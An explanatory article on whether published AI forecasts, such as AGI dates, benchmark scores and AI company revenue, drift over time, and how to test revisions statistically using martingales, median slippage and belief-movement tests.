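# Whether AI forecasts have been revised later over time, and how to test for a drift

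## What a forecast revision is, and what would count as a drift

An AI forecast is a dated statement about how artificial intelligence will develop, such as the year when machines will be able to do some kind of work, the score that models will reach on a test, or the money that an AI company will earn. Researchers, forecasting groups and companies publish these forecasts and replace them as news comes in. Each dated version is a *vintage* of the forecast, and the difference between two successive vintages is a *revision*. When a forecaster's revisions run in one direction on average, so that an observer could have predicted the next one, the forecast has a *drift*. If a forecaster's dates tend to move later, anyone planning around them can improve on the most recent date by allowing for the next revision in advance.

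Reports from 2026 can look contradictory. In January, newspapers reported that well-known forecasters had moved their dates later (for example, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*). In October, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that nearly everyone had underestimated how fast AI would advance.

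The January story and Todd's review can both be true, because the story was about revisions and the review was about errors. A *revision* is the gap between two forecasts, whereas a *forecast error* is the gap between a forecast and what happened. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 expects an event in 2030, changes this to 2032 a year later, and the event then happens in 2029. The original forecast was already a year too late, and the two-year revision increased the error to three years.

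Over a complete record the two quantities have to add up. If F₀, F₁, … Fₙ are successive forecasts and A is the outcome, then

F₀ − A = (F₀ − F₁) + (F₁ − F₂) + … + (Fₙ − A).

Each bracket except the last is a revision with its sign reversed, and the last is the error in the final forecast. That error is zero once the event has happened and the forecaster has updated the forecast to the actual date. Forecasts that began too late must therefore have moved earlier, on balance, by that point, but not necessarily before it. The most famous AI milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. The forecasters in the January stories do not think AGI has arrived, so their dates for it have a long history of revisions, but their errors cannot be measured yet.

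A forecast revision shows that a forecaster's view has changed, but it does not prove when the predicted event will happen. In April 2025, a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. When its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that November that things were going somewhat slower, the cognitive scientist Marcus concluded in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027. A year later, the group moved its forecast earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that all of them now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" likely in 2027, meaning roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Neither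 revision proves whether Marcus was right.

The sign of a forecast error can depend on which outcome one measures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a common measure, the *time horizon*, as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an AI succeeds with a given reliability. (It is not how long an AI can work alone.) Todd reports that most forecasters expected a horizon of three hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI and reached the opposite conclusion, that horizons on real work are much shorter than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest, and that the gap is growing. The two writers are partly judging different forecasts. Still, the same expectation could be too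 low for benchmark tasks and too high for office work, so anyone who claims that "forecasters were too slow" needs to say which outcome they mean.

### The parts of a forecast

Besides a year, such as "2030", a forecast includes a defined event, the date the forecast was made, a summary of the forecaster's uncertainty, and often a condition. A change in any of these can be mistaken for a change of mind about AI.

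The event being forecast causes the most trouble, because people use "timelines" to mean different things. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists some of them: the time until a system has certain capabilities, until it affects the physical world, until humans can no longer change the course of events, and until AI visibly takes over. The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" in a demanding sense. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the group calls top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI. The group also forecasts the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

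Similar-sounding definitions can produce very different forecast dates. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but a 50% chance that machines could do the same for every *occupation* only by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two events should come at about the same time. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap of about 70 years, though they suspect that the wording and order of the questions explain part of it.

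The same problem can occur within one person's record. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's AGI dates from 2018 to 2026 as a single series. The November 2020 entry comes from a remark about a "point of no return", the November 2023 entry from an estimate of when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs, and the April 2025 entry from a date for the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress in which AI improves AI. Kokotajlo may well have thought of these as nearly the same moment, but anyone else who computes revisions from the list has to assume so.

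The date of a forecast can also be hard to determine. Kokotajlo's team began drafting *AI 2027* in January 2024, when the year by which he gave AGI a 50% chance was 2027. By the time of publication, it was 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the scenario kept its year because 2027 was still his single most likely one, "and because it would be annoying to change". Rounding adds a smaller uncertainty. When a forecaster names only a year, the AI Futures Project plots the forecast at the middle of that year. Kokotajlo's "end of 2029" from August 2025 is therefore plotted at 2030.0 and his "around 2030" from November at 2030.5, and the half-year difference may come more from this convention than from new information.

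Readers most often drop a forecast's conditions. In their survey, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume in the HLMI question that science would continue without major disruption, but gave no such instruction in the question about occupations. Until August 2026 the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, while some of the forecasters assumed that they did not. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* set the condition that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. This condition makes the date earlier for anyone who thinks a deliberate slowdown is possible, even if their beliefs about the technology have not changed.

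### Mode, median and mean

Forecasters seldom believe in one year. They spread their belief over many, and then report a summary. Imagine a forecaster at the end of 2026 who holds these probabilities for some AI milestone:

| Year of arrival | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Running total | 25% | 45% | 60% | 70% | 85% | 100% |

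The *mode*, the single most likely year, is 2027. The *median*, the first year by which the chance has reached 50%, is 2029. The *mean*, which weights each year by its probability, falls in 2032, about 5.5 years after 2027 (0.20 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 + 0.15 × 8 + 0.15 × 23). The same forecaster could also report a probability by a fixed year, such as "70% by the end of 2030", and all four statements would describe the same beliefs.

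The mean is less stable than the mode or the median. If the last 15% of the probability moves from 2050 to 2080, the mean rises to almost 2037, while the other two don't change. If the forecaster gives any probability to "never", the mean has no finite value. This is a good reason to report medians, as most AI forecasters do.

Real forecast distributions are skewed in the same direction, because an event cannot happen in the past but can happen very late. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives three points from each forecaster's distribution for the Automated Coder. Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. His 10% date is about two and a half years before his median, while his 90% date is more than 40 years after it. Kokotajlo's corresponding dates were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030, a much narrower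 spread with the same skew.

When a forecast is skewed like this, comparing an old mode with a new median shows a delay even if the forecast has not changed. In the table above, the apparent delay is two years, although the forecaster has not changed a single number. The AI Futures Project made this complaint about the January press reports, which had compared the scenario's modal year with newer medians and with the output of a model run at median settings. The group conceded that it had not reported its own medians very prominently. (Lifland, in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, said that the scenario showed what the team thought most likely, and that one could debate whether that meant the median or the mode.) Kokotajlo's median did move later, however, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.

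The wording of the question also affects the forecast. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the years in which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In principle, both questions describe the same curve. But the 50% point was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for people who named probabilities. If a pollster switched wordings between two surveys, the forecast could appear to move by 17 years even if nobody had changed their mind.

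### Dates and quantities

Some forecasts predict when something will happen, and others predict how much of something there will be in a given year, such as a benchmark score or a company's sales. The two use different scales, and an upward revision has opposite meanings for them. Adding two years to a forecast date is pessimistic about AI progress, while adding two billion dollars to a sales forecast is optimistic. Averaging the two kinds of revision therefore requires first reversing the sign of one.

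A forecast of a quantity can sometimes be translated into a forecast of a date. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models had reached 94% by September 2026, so the forecast for 2026 was some 60 points too low, and Todd counts the progress as more than three years early. The translation works because everybody could follow a single score over time. AGI has no such score, and people disagree about how closely any measurable quantity tracks it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but pointed out that this need not follow. Someone may expect the same scores as Lifland but a much later AGI because they think benchmarks reveal less about it, and they can be exactly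 right about every score without ever revising the date.

Revenue is even further removed. AI companies usually quote *run-rate revenue*, also called annualized revenue, which is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year, so a month of $5 billion becomes $60 billion. *AI 2027* put the largest AI company's run-rate revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, but by Todd's figures Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Yet when Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario across many measures in August 2026, they judged that reality was moving at 70–90% of its pace, so the scenario had underestimated revenue while overestimating the overall pace.

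The two kinds of forecast also resolve at different times. A forecast for the end of 2026 can be scored then, whatever happens. The error in a date forecast can be measured exactly only once the event occurs, so early events are scored first. Someone who scores only the milestones that AI has already reached will tend to find that forecasters predicted dates that were too late, because many of the milestones they predicted too early have not happened yet and are missing from the sample.

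### Three hypotheses

One possibility is that forecast dates for AI slip later. In the extreme case, AGI is always ten years away, so the forecast date moves a year later every year. News from 2025 gave this view some support. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said in a newspaper story carried by the Irish Examiner that many people had pushed back their dates during the year as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were. For forecasts of quantities, the equivalent is a projection that the forecasters keep lowering.

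Forecast dates could instead move earlier, because forecasters keep underestimating AI and correct themselves too little each time. Zvi said something close to this in November 2026 about the shift towards shorter timelines. He said many of the changes looked like people making up for an earlier failure to update, and that they should have made them months before. If he was right, those changes were drift in the strict sense, because an attentive observer could have predicted them. The equivalent for quantities is a projection that keeps rising.

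The revisions may instead have no predictable direction. Wiblin (2026) describes expectations of AGI moving sharply closer in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, and then further away than before in the second half of the year. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Large swings are compatible with good forecasting if they respond to major news and nobody could have known their direction beforehand.

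Economists have long judged forecasts by whether their revisions are unpredictable. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster makes it. Only new information should then change the forecast, so past revisions should not help predict the next one. Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, likewise showed that a rational forecaster's successive revisions to a forecast of the same event should fluctuate randomly. The forecasts Nordhaus tested, which covered the economy, energy use and oil prices, did not meet this standard, because their revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests.

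That result is about momentum, which is a different fault from a fixed lean. Each revision tended to go in the same direction as the one before, as if forecasters took in news gradually. A forecaster with this habit may push dates later for a year and earlier for the next, and so show no lean over the two years, but each revision would still be predictable from the previous one. AI forecasts could have either fault, or both.

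A run of revisions in one direction is weak evidence of a drift. Kokotajlo moved his median later four times between February 2025 and January 2026. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, four in a row would all be later one time in 16, and his next move, in April 2026, was earlier. Forecasters also learn from one another, so their revisions are not independent. Kokotajlo said the main reason for the first of those four moves was an argument that Lifland had helped to develop. The odds of a later move are also not quite even, because each year that passes without the event is new information that pushes the median somewhat later, even for a forecaster who has made no mistake.

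## How far a forecast date should move when the forecaster has made no mistake

Testing a forecaster's revisions for drift requires knowing which revisions a faultless forecaster would have made. A faultless forecaster here is one whose probabilities are consistent with one another, change only in response to evidence, and match how often things happen, so that about 60% of the events with a forecast of 60% come true. For such a forecaster, the probability that a milestone arrives by a fixed year does not rise or fall on average, but the median date tends to move later for as long as the milestone has not arrived.

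### The probability of arrival by a fixed year

Let p be today's probability that some milestone arrives by the end of 2028. During the coming year the forecaster will learn one of several possible things, n₁, n₂ and so on, and will then hold the probability P(arrival | nᵢ), the chance of arrival given that news. Averaging these future probabilities, each weighted by the chance of the news that would lead to it, gives

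Σ P(nᵢ) × P(arrival | nᵢ) = Σ P(arrival and nᵢ) = P(arrival) = p.

If a forecaster has made no mistake, the expected value of their next forecast is their current forecast. This follows from the law of total expectation, applied to a yes-or-no event, and mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. In their lecture *Beliefs Across Time*, Denain and Steinhardt describe someone who forecasts Friday's weather every week, and who always puts the chance of rain at 80% on Monday and 20% on Tuesday. It cannot rain on both 80% and 20% of Fridays, so at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, and the forecaster ought to notice after a few weeks.

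The martingale property requires the average change in a forecast to be zero, but the direction of the next change can still be easy to guess. Lewis (2023) makes this point in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, a response to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a sane person's beliefs would follow a random walk. His example is the 2022 French election, in which forecasters gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning some months ahead. Someone who thinks Macron is the favourite should also expect the next poll to be good for him more often than not. Suppose good news would raise the forecast to 63%, bad news would lower it to 54%, and good news is twice as likely. The average is still 60%, but the forecast will rise two times out of three.

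If a milestone could arrive at any time, the probability that it arrives by a deadline such as 2028 will usually fall a little each month and occasionally jump to 100%. A good forecaster would therefore normally make a long run of small reductions on such a question. Lewis points out that going straight to 0% to get ahead of those reductions would be overconfident.

### Why the median date slips

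The simplest case is an event with a constant *hazard*, meaning that its chance per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet, never changes. With a continuous hazard of 10% a year, the chance that the event has not happened after t years is e^(−0.1t). This reaches one half at t = ln 2 / 0.1, so the median date is about 6.9 years away. (With a 10% chance in each calendar year, it would be 6.6 years away.) If a year passes without the event, the median is again 6.9 years away. A forecaster who gives a median of December 2032 at the start of 2026 should therefore give December 2033 a year later, and should keep adding a year for each year that passes without the event, even though none of the forecasts was mistaken.

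The *mean* date in this example is ten years away, and its expected change over the next year is zero. There is a 90.5% chance that the event does not happen that year, in which case the mean moves one year later. There is a 9.5% chance that it does happen, in which case the forecaster replaces the mean with the actual date, which is 9.5 years earlier on average. Weighted by their probabilities, these two changes cancel. The median still moves later by 0.3 years on average, even if one includes the cases in which the event happens. AGI might never come, so one would have to average over only the cases in which it does. The LessWrong post *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* lists this option.

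Now take a forecaster who at the start of 2026 gives a milestone a 20% chance in each of the five years from 2026 to 2030, spread evenly within the year. As long as nothing happens, the forecaster crosses off the year that has passed and divides the probability equally among those that remain:

| Start of | Median date, if still waiting | Chance of arrival by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | mid-2028 | 60% |
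| 2027 | end of 2028 | 50% |
| 2028 | mid-2029 | 33% |
| 2029 | end of 2029 | 0% |
| 2030 | mid-2030 | 0% |

If the milestone does not arrive in 2026, the median moves half a year later, and the probability of arrival by the end of 2028 falls from 60% to 50%. This fall is consistent with the martingale property because there was also a 20% chance that the milestone would arrive in 2026, which would have raised the probability to 100%. The average over both cases is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%, the original probability. If the milestone does not arrive before 2030, the forecaster will have announced four delays in a row, which had a 20% chance under the original forecast.

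The slippage was one year per year in the first example and half a year per year in the second. A general rule covers both. Let S(t) be the chance that the event has not happened by time t, and h(t) the hazard at that time. Someone still waiting at time t has a median m for which S(m) = S(t)/2. Differentiating both sides gives

dm/dt = h(t) / h(m).

If the only news is that AGI has not arrived, the median date moves later at a rate equal to the hazard now divided by the hazard at the median date. Most people who extrapolate trends in AI believe that AGI is less likely to arrive this year than in their median year, if it has not arrived by then, so their median should move later by less than a year per year. If someone's hazard is 1% now and 10% at the median date, their median should move later by about five weeks per year.

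The median can also move later by more than a year per year when the forecaster does not know the hazard and takes each year without success as evidence that it is low. Tom Davidson built such a model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, treating each year of AI research as one attempt with an unknown chance of success. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) illustrates the model with a forecaster who starts at a 1% chance per year. After 100 failures, the estimate falls to 1 in 200 if the forecaster held the 1% loosely, but only to 1 in 110 if they held it ten times as firmly. Each further year without success moves the median date by two years in the first case and by about 1.07 years in the second. Davidson lists as a weakness that the model ignores how close AI already is to the goal, so it suits a forecaster who knows almost nothing about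 the technology.

A forecaster's old probability distribution can be used to calculate how far the median should move as years pass without AGI, and the result can be compared with the forecaster's later dates. AI Futures Project lists a February 2024 forecast in which Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of AGI within about three years. His rough probabilities by year were: 15% each for 2024, 2025 and 2026, 10% for 2027, 5% each for 2028 and 2029, 3% for 2030, and 2% for each of the next few years. These put his median in mid-2027. If he had only removed each year that passed without AGI, his median would have been mid-2028 at the start of 2025 and the end of 2029 at the start of 2026. He gave 2028 in February 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026. The passing of years without AGI could therefore account for about two and a half of the three and a half years by which his date moved.

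That calculation uses numbers that Kokotajlo made up on the spot, and he did not explain his revisions this way. For the first revision, he thought that events such as the slowdown in gains from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) had probably made him receptive to Lifland's argument. Even so, his 2024 forecast already implied most of the shift to later dates that critics saw as a retreat.

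By the same arithmetic, crossing off 2026 as well would have moved his median to spring 2033. Instead, in April 2026, AI Futures Project moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The months that had passed without an Automated Coder should have pushed both dates slightly later, so the news that moved them earlier must have had a slightly larger effect than the published revisions show.

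Forecasters can also rule out early dates before the dates have passed. AGI in 2027 would probably have required unusually fast progress in 2025. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt counted the absence of such progress as evidence. He calculated that, with time horizons doubling every 170 days, AI was still four years from doing month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Like a year passing without AGI, such evidence moves the median later by making early dates less likely.

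News other than the passage of time can move a forecast date earlier. Lewis argues that when a distribution has a long tail, evidence will usually move the average towards the most likely outcome and occasionally move it far out along the tail. Forecasts of AI dates have their long tail on the late side, so a forecaster who keeps learning might make many small moves earlier and a few large ones later. This weakens any rule that an honest forecaster's AI date must move later. The half-year and one-year figures are the shifts to expect from the passage of time alone.

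### Reached milestones and open ones

Suppose a forecaster says that each of 100 unrelated milestones is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2026 to 2030, and is right about the probabilities. By the end of 2028, about 60 of them will have arrived. For each of the other 40, the forecaster will have moved the median from mid-2028 to the end of 2029. Anyone who compares the forecaster's current dates with the old ones will find that all 40 have moved later by a year and a half.

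The 60 reached milestones give the opposite impression, because they arrived in mid-2027 on average, a year before the original median. These 60 milestones that came one year early offset the 40 that are now expected a year and a half late. An analyst therefore has to keep the reached milestones in the sample and enter their actual dates as the final forecasts.

If a milestone has a chance p of arriving by the deadline and a chance q of arriving in the coming year, the average probability among cases still open a year later is (p − q)/(1 − q), whatever else the forecaster learns during the year. This is less than p unless q is zero or p is 100%, and the difference is the size of the distortion. With p = 60% and q = 20%, the formula gives the 50% in the table.

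These effects change how to read the comparison in Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. It covers 32 AI milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, that AI researchers forecast in Grace's surveys in both 2016 and 2022. Over those six years, the typical forecast date moved later by three years. (The mean moved later by only one year, because the dates for three distant milestones became much earlier.) Alexander placed the three-year shift halfway between an ideal world, where dates change only in response to real news, and "Platt's Law", the observation that forecasters always put transformative AI about 30 years away.

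When a milestone has not arrived after six years, a forecaster can have good reason to move its date later without having made a mistake. A forecaster who in 2016 had spread the probability evenly over the next 20 years should have moved the median three years later by 2022. With a constant hazard, the median should have moved by six years, which keeps the milestone the same distance away, as in Platt's Law. Alexander has better evidence of error in the milestones that AI had already reached, because non-arrival cannot explain why their dates moved later. A program beat top professionals at poker in 2019, and his judges agreed that this met the survey's description. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected it in 2019, but those surveyed in 2022 said 2027. The 2022 group also gave 2025 for grouping unfamiliar objects into classes, which AI had managed in 2021.

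### How much a forecaster's probabilities should move

A forecaster can avoid leaning in either direction and still change their mind too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a way to test for this without knowing what the forecaster learned. They define *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and *uncertainty* as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a forecaster who updates correctly, the two are related:

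expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty.

The proof takes one line of algebra. If p becomes p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The first factor on the right is already known when the forecaster holds p, and the second averages zero by the martingale property, so the whole expression averages zero.

In the 2026–2030 example, the probability of arrival by the end of 2028 starts at 0.6, with uncertainty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. After one year:

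| Outcome of 2026 | Chance | New probability | Movement | New uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone arrives | 20% | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Nothing happens | 80% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Average movement is 0.04, which equals the fall in average uncertainty from 0.24 to 0.20. Uncertainty is zero when the question resolves, so the expected total movement is 0.24.

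Uncertainty rises slightly in the more likely case. The AI Futures Project made a similar point about the spread of its dates when a reader asked whether another year of data should make it more certain about the Automated Coder. It said the spread should shrink on average, "or else we're messing something up", but could easily grow if timelines turned out longer, because the probability would then extend over more years.

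If movement repeatedly exceeds the fall in uncertainty, the forecaster is changing their mind by more than they are learning. Augenblick and Rabin link this to overreacting to news and giving too little weight to what one already knew. Too little movement can come from underreacting or from clinging to an early opinion. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% too much movement on average. On the betting exchange Betfair, movement nearly equalled the fall in uncertainty once they had removed very rapid price changes.

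*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AI forecasters are like other people, they may move their dates too far after a minor model release and not far enough after a major one.

The test would be hard to apply to one person's AGI forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main version only when total movement across the questions is at least 3. A question that starts at 50% contributes 0.25 on average before it resolves, so this takes about a dozen resolved questions. For a single question starting at 50%, they prove that a rational forecaster has less than a 5% chance of movement above about 2.07, but reaching that level would take 52 swings of 20 percentage points. The minimum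 of 3 also protects against a false alarm when a forecast creeps in the same direction for hundreds of days, as it can under a constant hazard. A naive test would treat those tiny steps as strong evidence of irrationality.

Excess movement is also a different fault from drift. The factor (2p − 1) is zero at 50%, so a forecaster who always moved from 50% to 75% would pass the test even though the change was predictable. Augenblick and Rabin say that other tests are better at finding a drift towards one outcome. Economists use regressions and sign tests for this, and these need a properly assembled record.

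### Forecasts of revenue

A forecast of a company's 2028 revenue is for a fixed year, so it doesn't shift merely because time passes, and no cases drop out of the sample by happening early. If the forecast is a mean, the law of total expectation implies that the average of next year's possible forecasts equals today's forecast.

However, companies rarely say that they are publishing a mean. They tend to publish a "base case", which may be closer to a median or a mode. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, note that a rational person asked for a single number may give a mean, a median, a mode or some mixture, and propose tests that allow for this. The choice matters whenever the distribution is skewed, as it usually is for a young company's future sales.

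Suppose a company has a 20% chance of succeeding with a new product. It will earn $400 billion in 2028 if the product succeeds and $100 billion otherwise, and it will know which within a year.

| Forecast of 2028 revenue | Today | Product fails (80%) | Product succeeds (20%) | Average after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $160bn | $100bn | $400bn | $160bn |
| Median or base case | $100bn | $100bn | $400bn | $160bn |

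The expected change in the mean is zero, but the mean falls in four cases out of five. The base case never falls, and on average it is revised up by $60 billion. An analyst who treated the base case as a mean would wrongly conclude that the company was systematically pessimistic, when it had only reported the most likely outcome. Lewis makes a similar point about the expected value of a start-up, which gradually falls towards zero in most cases and rises sharply in a few.

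The gap can be large with smoother distributions too. A common choice for company revenue is the *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Suppose the median is $100 billion and the outcome has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of two of that. Then the mode is about $61 billion and the mean about $128 billion. A company that reported the mode as its forecast could expect to raise that forecast over time.

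Analysts usually compare revisions of fast-growing quantities as ratios or logarithms, because the same dollar change is proportionally smaller when the quantity is larger. A $5 billion increase is a 50% revision to a $10 billion forecast but only a 5% revision to a $100 billion forecast. An average in dollars would count the two equally, and revisions to the latest and largest forecasts would soon dominate it. Logarithms also treat rises and falls symmetrically. If a forecast doubles and then halves, it returns to its original value, and its log revisions of +0.69 and −0.69 cancel, whereas its percentage changes of +100% and −50% do not.

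In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues noted that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expected growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold a year as the current rate. Over two years, tenfold annual growth multiplies revenue by 100 and fivefold growth by 25, so a forecaster who switched from the first rate to the second would cut a two-year revenue forecast by three quarters. The growth rate also determines how much time a revenue revision represents. A 50% upward revision equals about two months of growth for a company that grows tenfold a year, and about seven months for one that doubles its revenue each year.

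Taking logarithms can make forecasts appear to drift when they don't. In the example of the new product, the mean forecast has an 80% chance of falling to 0.625 times its old value and a 20% chance of rising to 2.5 times. The average ratio is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1, as it should be for a faultless forecaster, but the average change in the logarithm is −0.19, which wrongly suggests that the forecaster tends to cut forecasts by 17%. The ratio of the new forecast to the old one is therefore the safer measure for mean forecasts. Logarithms suit median forecasts of a lognormal quantity, because the logarithm of that quantity follows a bell curve, whose median and mean are equal.

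It is harder to judge whether a revenue forecast moves too much. Augenblick and Rabin extend their identity to mean forecasts of any quantity, with the variance replacing p(1 − p). In the example, the variance is 14,400 (in squared billions of dollars), and the expected squared revision is 0.8 × 60² + 0.2 × 240², which is also 14,400. But they also prove that without some information about the spread, any series of mean forecasts, however erratic, could have come from a rational forecaster. The test therefore cannot show that a company revises its 2028 forecast too much if the company publishes only a single figure and no range.

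A company could avoid most of these difficulties by publishing the chance that its revenue will stay below a fixed amount, such as $100 billion. Foster and Stine (2021) show in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* that this probability is a martingale whatever the shape of the distribution. If it starts at π, its squared changes should add up to π(1 − π) on average by the time the result is known. A larger total is a sign that the forecasts are too volatile.

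## Assembling a record of forecasts and testing it

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts how 15 forecasts of when AGI will arrive changed between 2023 and April 2026. Thirteen are by individuals, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The other two are from the forecasting site Metaculus and from FutureSearch, which sells AI tools for research and forecasting. Most of the forecasts moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 several moved later, and only Todd's moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, every forecast that changed moved earlier.

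The chart could show a drift towards earlier dates with one interruption, or three reactions to three batches of news. The answer depends on how the author assembled the record and which test we apply to it. The author was open about the compromises involved, so the chart is a good case to work through.

### Building the record

An analyst who has seen which way the predicted dates moved can bias the result with every later choice. The analyst should therefore settle on the event, sources, statistic, forecasters and start date, in roughly that order, before any testing.

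The first step is to define the event being forecast. FutureSearch looked for forecasts of when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It admitted that this definition was a stretch for some of the forecasters, and that it was debatable whether a "superhuman coder" is the same thing as an AI that can do 99% of remote work. A loose match does little harm if each forecaster keeps to one definition, because the same mismatch affects both vintages and mostly cancels out of the revision. Switching definitions between vintages does distort the revision, and FutureSearch said forecasters often do this.

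Next, the analyst collects every dated version of each forecast from the original page or an archived copy, because a later summary may leave out forecasts that seem unimportant in hindsight. The record should include forecasts that repeat an old date. These count as revisions of zero, and leaving them out makes people look more changeable than they are. FutureSearch included only people who had published at least two specific forecasts with some indication of uncertainty, and remarked that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions or don't update them. Its chart therefore covers people who publish updates, and they may change their minds more than others do.

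FutureSearch also rounded the dates of people's forecasts to four points: 2023 or before, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026. This made the chart easier to read, but it merges revisions. Kokotajlo's forecasts from August 2025, November 2025 and January 2026 could all fall under "late 2025", and a reader would then see one forecast instead of three.

The analyst then needs to convert the forecasts to a single statistic, such as a median or the probability of arrival by a fixed year. If a forecaster has published several points of a distribution, the analyst can interpolate between them. Lifland's August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder gave 10% by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030, and a straight line between these points gives about 34% by the end of 2028. The conversion is less reliable when the forecaster has given only a range. FutureSearch's author wanted 80% intervals for everyone,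 but people had used different kinds of range, so the author had to guess or extrapolate. If someone gives 2027–2040 as a 90% range and the analyst reads it as an 80% range, the analyst will record the probability of arrival before 2027 as 10% instead of 5%.

The record should follow the same people throughout. In February 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia announced that the 50 economists in its Survey of Professional Forecasters expected growth at an annual rate of 0.7% that quarter, down from 2.2% in the previous survey. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, pointed out that eight of the 50 had not answered the previous survey, and six people who had answered it were gone. Some of the fall could therefore have come from pessimists replacing optimists.

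In an example from Engelberg and colleagues, two forecasters expect inflation of 4% and two expect 2%, so the average is 3%. If one of those expecting 2% doesn't answer the next survey, the average rises to 3.3% although nobody has changed their mind. Such dropouts matter more when forecasters' differences persist, and Engelberg and colleagues found that people who expected high inflation in one survey tended to expect it in others. They recommend following individuals, or at least a group with fixed membership. FutureSearch's author charted individuals for the same reason.

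A *matched sample*, which keeps only the forecasters who answered the same question both times, solves this problem but can exclude many forecasters. The Philadelphia Fed's staff once considered using only people who had answered every survey from early 1999 to mid-2004, and found that there were none. Matching each survey only with the one before it loses fewer people. But if forecasters stop answering because events have made their forecasts look wrong, those who remain will look steadier than the whole group was.

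Finally, the analyst has to choose a start date without looking at the results. The choice matters a great deal, because the mean revision depends only on the first and last forecasts:

(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n = (Fₙ − F₀) / n.

The total revision is the difference between the first and last forecasts, so it depends on which start and end dates are chosen. On FutureSearch's chart, forecast dates move later from early to late 2025, then earlier from late 2025 to April 2026. A neutral rule would be to start from each person's first published forecast. Starting from a famous forecast because it later slipped biases the sample toward finding that forecasts move later.

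### A probability is easier to test than a date

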